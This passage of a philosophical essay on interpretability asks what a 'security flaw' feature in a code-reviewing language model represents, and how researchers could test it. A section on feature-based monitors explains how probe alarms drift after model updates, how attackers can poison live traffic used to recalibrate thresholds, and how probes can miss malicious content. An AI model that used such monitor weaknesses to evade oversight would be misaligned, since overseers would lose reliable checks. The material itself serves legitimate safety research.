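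Williams, who draws on Shea's theory, argues that this depends on the kind of training. Most language models first learn to predict the next token, and their weights are adjusted according to how far each prediction was from the actual text. A feature that responds to flaws might improve these predictions because programmers often write a warning or a correction after flawed code. But if they write the same things after harmless code that looks similar, this stage of training doesn't teach the model to tell the two apart. A historical theory might then imply, as Segal holds, that the content was broad from the start.

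Many models also receive a second kind of training, in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Williams argues that if the raters prefer true answers because they are true, the facts help to shape the model. Suppose Poland's capital moves and a model still answers "Warsaw". On this view, the model has succeeded if it learned only to predict text, because people still usually write "Warsaw", but it has failed if it also learned from raters who cared about truth. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that this second kind of training can connect a model's internal states to the world, even if the model has no camera or body.

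But raters make mistakes. If they can't tell a real flaw from code that only looks flawed, they will reward false warnings as readily as true ones. The feature may then have survived because it responded to what raters took to be flaws. Someone who appeals to training therefore needs to know how carefully the raters checked the code.

Williams also allows that a model trained only to predict text might represent facts about the world as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. The standard of success for the whole model therefore doesn't settle what each of its internal states represents.

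### Which differences an experiment could reveal

Researchers could learn a lot about the security feature by testing it on new inputs. They could alter the template so that an outsider could supply one of the pieces of text. If the feature then became much more active, it would be distinguishing real flaws from lookalikes. They could also write code with security flaws that don't involve joining text. If the feature stayed inactive on all of these, "security flaw" would be a poor label on almost any view.

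They could also study what later layers do with the feature. Perhaps these layers produce a warning only after checking that an outsider can supply the text. The feature would then be a preliminary alert, which would favour the broader content on Segal's principle that a stage represents what the next stage uses. If later layers produced a warning without this check, the narrower content would be more plausible.

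Researchers can't assume that the feature has the same effect everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared how the model's output changed. They found that a feature can be easy to interpret and affect the output without providing a stable direction for steering. An experiment on the training passages might therefore be a poor guide to what the feature does in the firm's code.

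In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) propose a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly uses a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the model's activity as plural, and then shift the activity towards singular. If the model now gets the verb right, they have some evidence that it made the original mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

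The same test could work on the security feature. If the model warns about the template, and the warning disappears when researchers reduce the feature's activity, the feature helped cause the false warning. But a defender of the broader content would expect the same result, because on that view the feature correctly indicated that the code looked open to attack, and a later layer wrongly treated it as vulnerable. Millière and Buckner accept that the test works only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness, and here the theories supply different ones.

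Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) why even complete knowledge of a network might not remove this problem. In a task they discuss, someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Two circles and two squares get a "yes", while two circles and a square with a star get a "no". One way to do the task is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the results. Geiger and others had earlier found this procedure in a neural network after redescribing its activity by rotating the space of possible states.

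Suppose a network follows the procedure except that one unmatched pair puts it into the state it normally enters for a match. Researchers would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair, but they could also write the exception into the procedure, which gives a description that fits the network perfectly and attributes no mistake to it. To call this a mistake, they have to prefer the simpler description even though it is less exact. Similarly, the security feature either detects flaws and responds to lookalikes by mistake, or detects both and makes no mistakes.

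Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler description. It may lead to better predictions, or the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it. Researchers could look for the second in the code reviewer. If the model usually withdrew its warning after reading the template again, that would be some reason to call the warning a mistake by the model's own standard, but it would not show whether the feature was wrong or a later layer had misused it.

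A theory can also affect how researchers should score an experiment. In 2023 Chen and colleagues changed the activity of two language models so that it matched a city's true location less closely. The models became worse at saying which country the city was in, which suggests that they used the information about location. Williams objects that both models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how true. Williams adds that they should have tested a rival explanation, that the models rely on which words occur together. The two explanations lead to different predictions where, for example, people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

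Even once researchers know how a model would respond to every input and every change to its activity, some disagreement about content will remain. They could investigate the historical view's further claims by, for example, training a new model without any flawed code and seeing whether a similar feature developed. This would help show what caused the feature, but not whether that cause also fixes its content.

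### Monitors that use features

A firm that uses the security feature as an alarm mainly needs to know how often the alarm is wrong, and the firm's purpose determines what counts as wrong. It wants to find flaws, so a response to the template is a false alarm whatever the feature represents. In the researchers' sample, 5 per cent of the activations were on harmless code, but at the firm 90 per cent are. On every view, the firm has to measure the error rate again on its own code. It also has to look for flaws that the feature missed, since those don't appear in a list of activations.

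Several recent papers support this advice. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on new data without changing the model. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of what it is meant to detect higher than a random example of anything else. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When moved from one collection of mathematics problems to another, ordinary probes had an AUROC of only 63.0 per cent, while probes that used a set of reference examples reached 75.3 per cent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers detecting attempts to misuse Google's models for cyberattacks, also concludes that changes in the data remain a difficult problem.

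A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good alarm. Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, two harmful ones score 7 and 8, and the alarm goes off at 5 or above. Then an update to the model adds 2 to every score. The harmful prompts still score higher than all the harmless ones, so the AUROC is still perfect, but two of the four harmless prompts now set off the alarm.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in real models. After ordinary updates, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold changed, although the AUROC changed little. Resetting the threshold with a trusted set of harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. Resetting it with live traffic was riskier because the proportion of harmful prompts can change and attackers can add misleading ones.

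Even near-perfect scores leave some doubt about what a monitor detects. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a monitor can score 0.998 out of 1 on this kind of measure without identifying malicious content. It may be detecting something that happened to accompany malicious content in the test data.

The four views differ over what went wrong at the firm. If training fixes content, the feature misrepresents the template, so the model has made an error. If the content was always broader, the feature worked properly and the researchers' label was wrong. If present surroundings fix content, the label was right when the researchers chose it but is now out of date. On Egan's view, the label no longer suits the purpose.

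The best repair depends on what later layers do with the feature's activity, not on these verdicts. If later layers turn it into false warnings, the model gives bad advice and the developers may need to retrain it. If later layers already correct for the template, the model's advice is fine and only the alarm needs changing, perhaps by adding a check for the template. Engineers can find out which is the case without a theory of content.

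### Whether researchers need a theory of content

This may suggest that interpretability researchers can do without such a theory. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pragmatist position that treats two theories as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions and interventions. A pragmatist could test the security feature thoroughly and then decline to choose between the four views. But the paper warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for claiming success on easy tests and avoiding harder questions about new settings. A researcher who tested the feature only on the 95 training passages would be making that mistake.

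Landau and Keren think engineers can usefully call any internal encoding of data a representation without saying what fixes its content. They ask for a theory only when researchers claim more, for example that models represent the structure of reality. Baker and colleagues also don't look for a single definition, because different projects need different ones. In their example, a brain area responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. If representing is just carrying information, the area represents "face or outlet" and is right both times, but if its task is to identify other people, it misrepresents the outlet. The same choice applies to the security feature, and researchers who call its response to the template a mistake are assuming a task too.

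Others think researchers need more than this. Millière and Buckner argue that without a theory of content, nobody can tell a real representation, which can be wrong, from a state that merely passes on a causal influence. Williams and colleagues argue that philosophical work on content can also improve experiments. They cite Harding's criticism that the deletion method used on BERT can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from another property correlated with it. They also consider the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They reply that these researchers can contribute, but will probably overlook useful distinctions or reinvent them.

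Their best example is lie detection. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly. They also argued that a state can't be a belief unless the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and changed the model's activity to see whether its output changed. The philosophers' objection led to a better experiment, but it was mainly about what makes a state a belief, not about what fixes its content.

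Lie detection also depends on what the model's activity represents, because lying means saying what you believe to be false. If the activity represents truth, a mismatch between it and the model's answer could be a sign of lying. If it represents what most people would say, the mismatch may show only that the model disagrees with most people. Researchers can test for this difference with true statements that few people believe, so this problem is easier than deciding whether the security feature was wrong about the template.

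Chalmers considers explaining a model purely by its computations, without contents. He thinks this might predict what the model does, but would be hard for people to follow, would not give the model's reasons and might miss generalisations. He also considers the objection that if content depends on the environment, nobody can discover it by looking inside a model. One reply is to give the interpreter facts about the environment too, though he admits that it may be unclear which facts to include and that some may be unknown. Another is to look only for narrow content, which he thinks is enough for many purposes. He also suggests a compromise in which researchers use facts about the environment when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

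For the security feature, a description of this kind might be "code like the code that usually contained flaws in the training data". The researchers could add that they found flaws in 95 of the 100 passages that activated the feature most. A firm reading this would know to check its own code before relying on the alarm. Supporters of all four views could accept the figure as evidence, but they would still disagree about whether the feature is wrong when it responds to the template.
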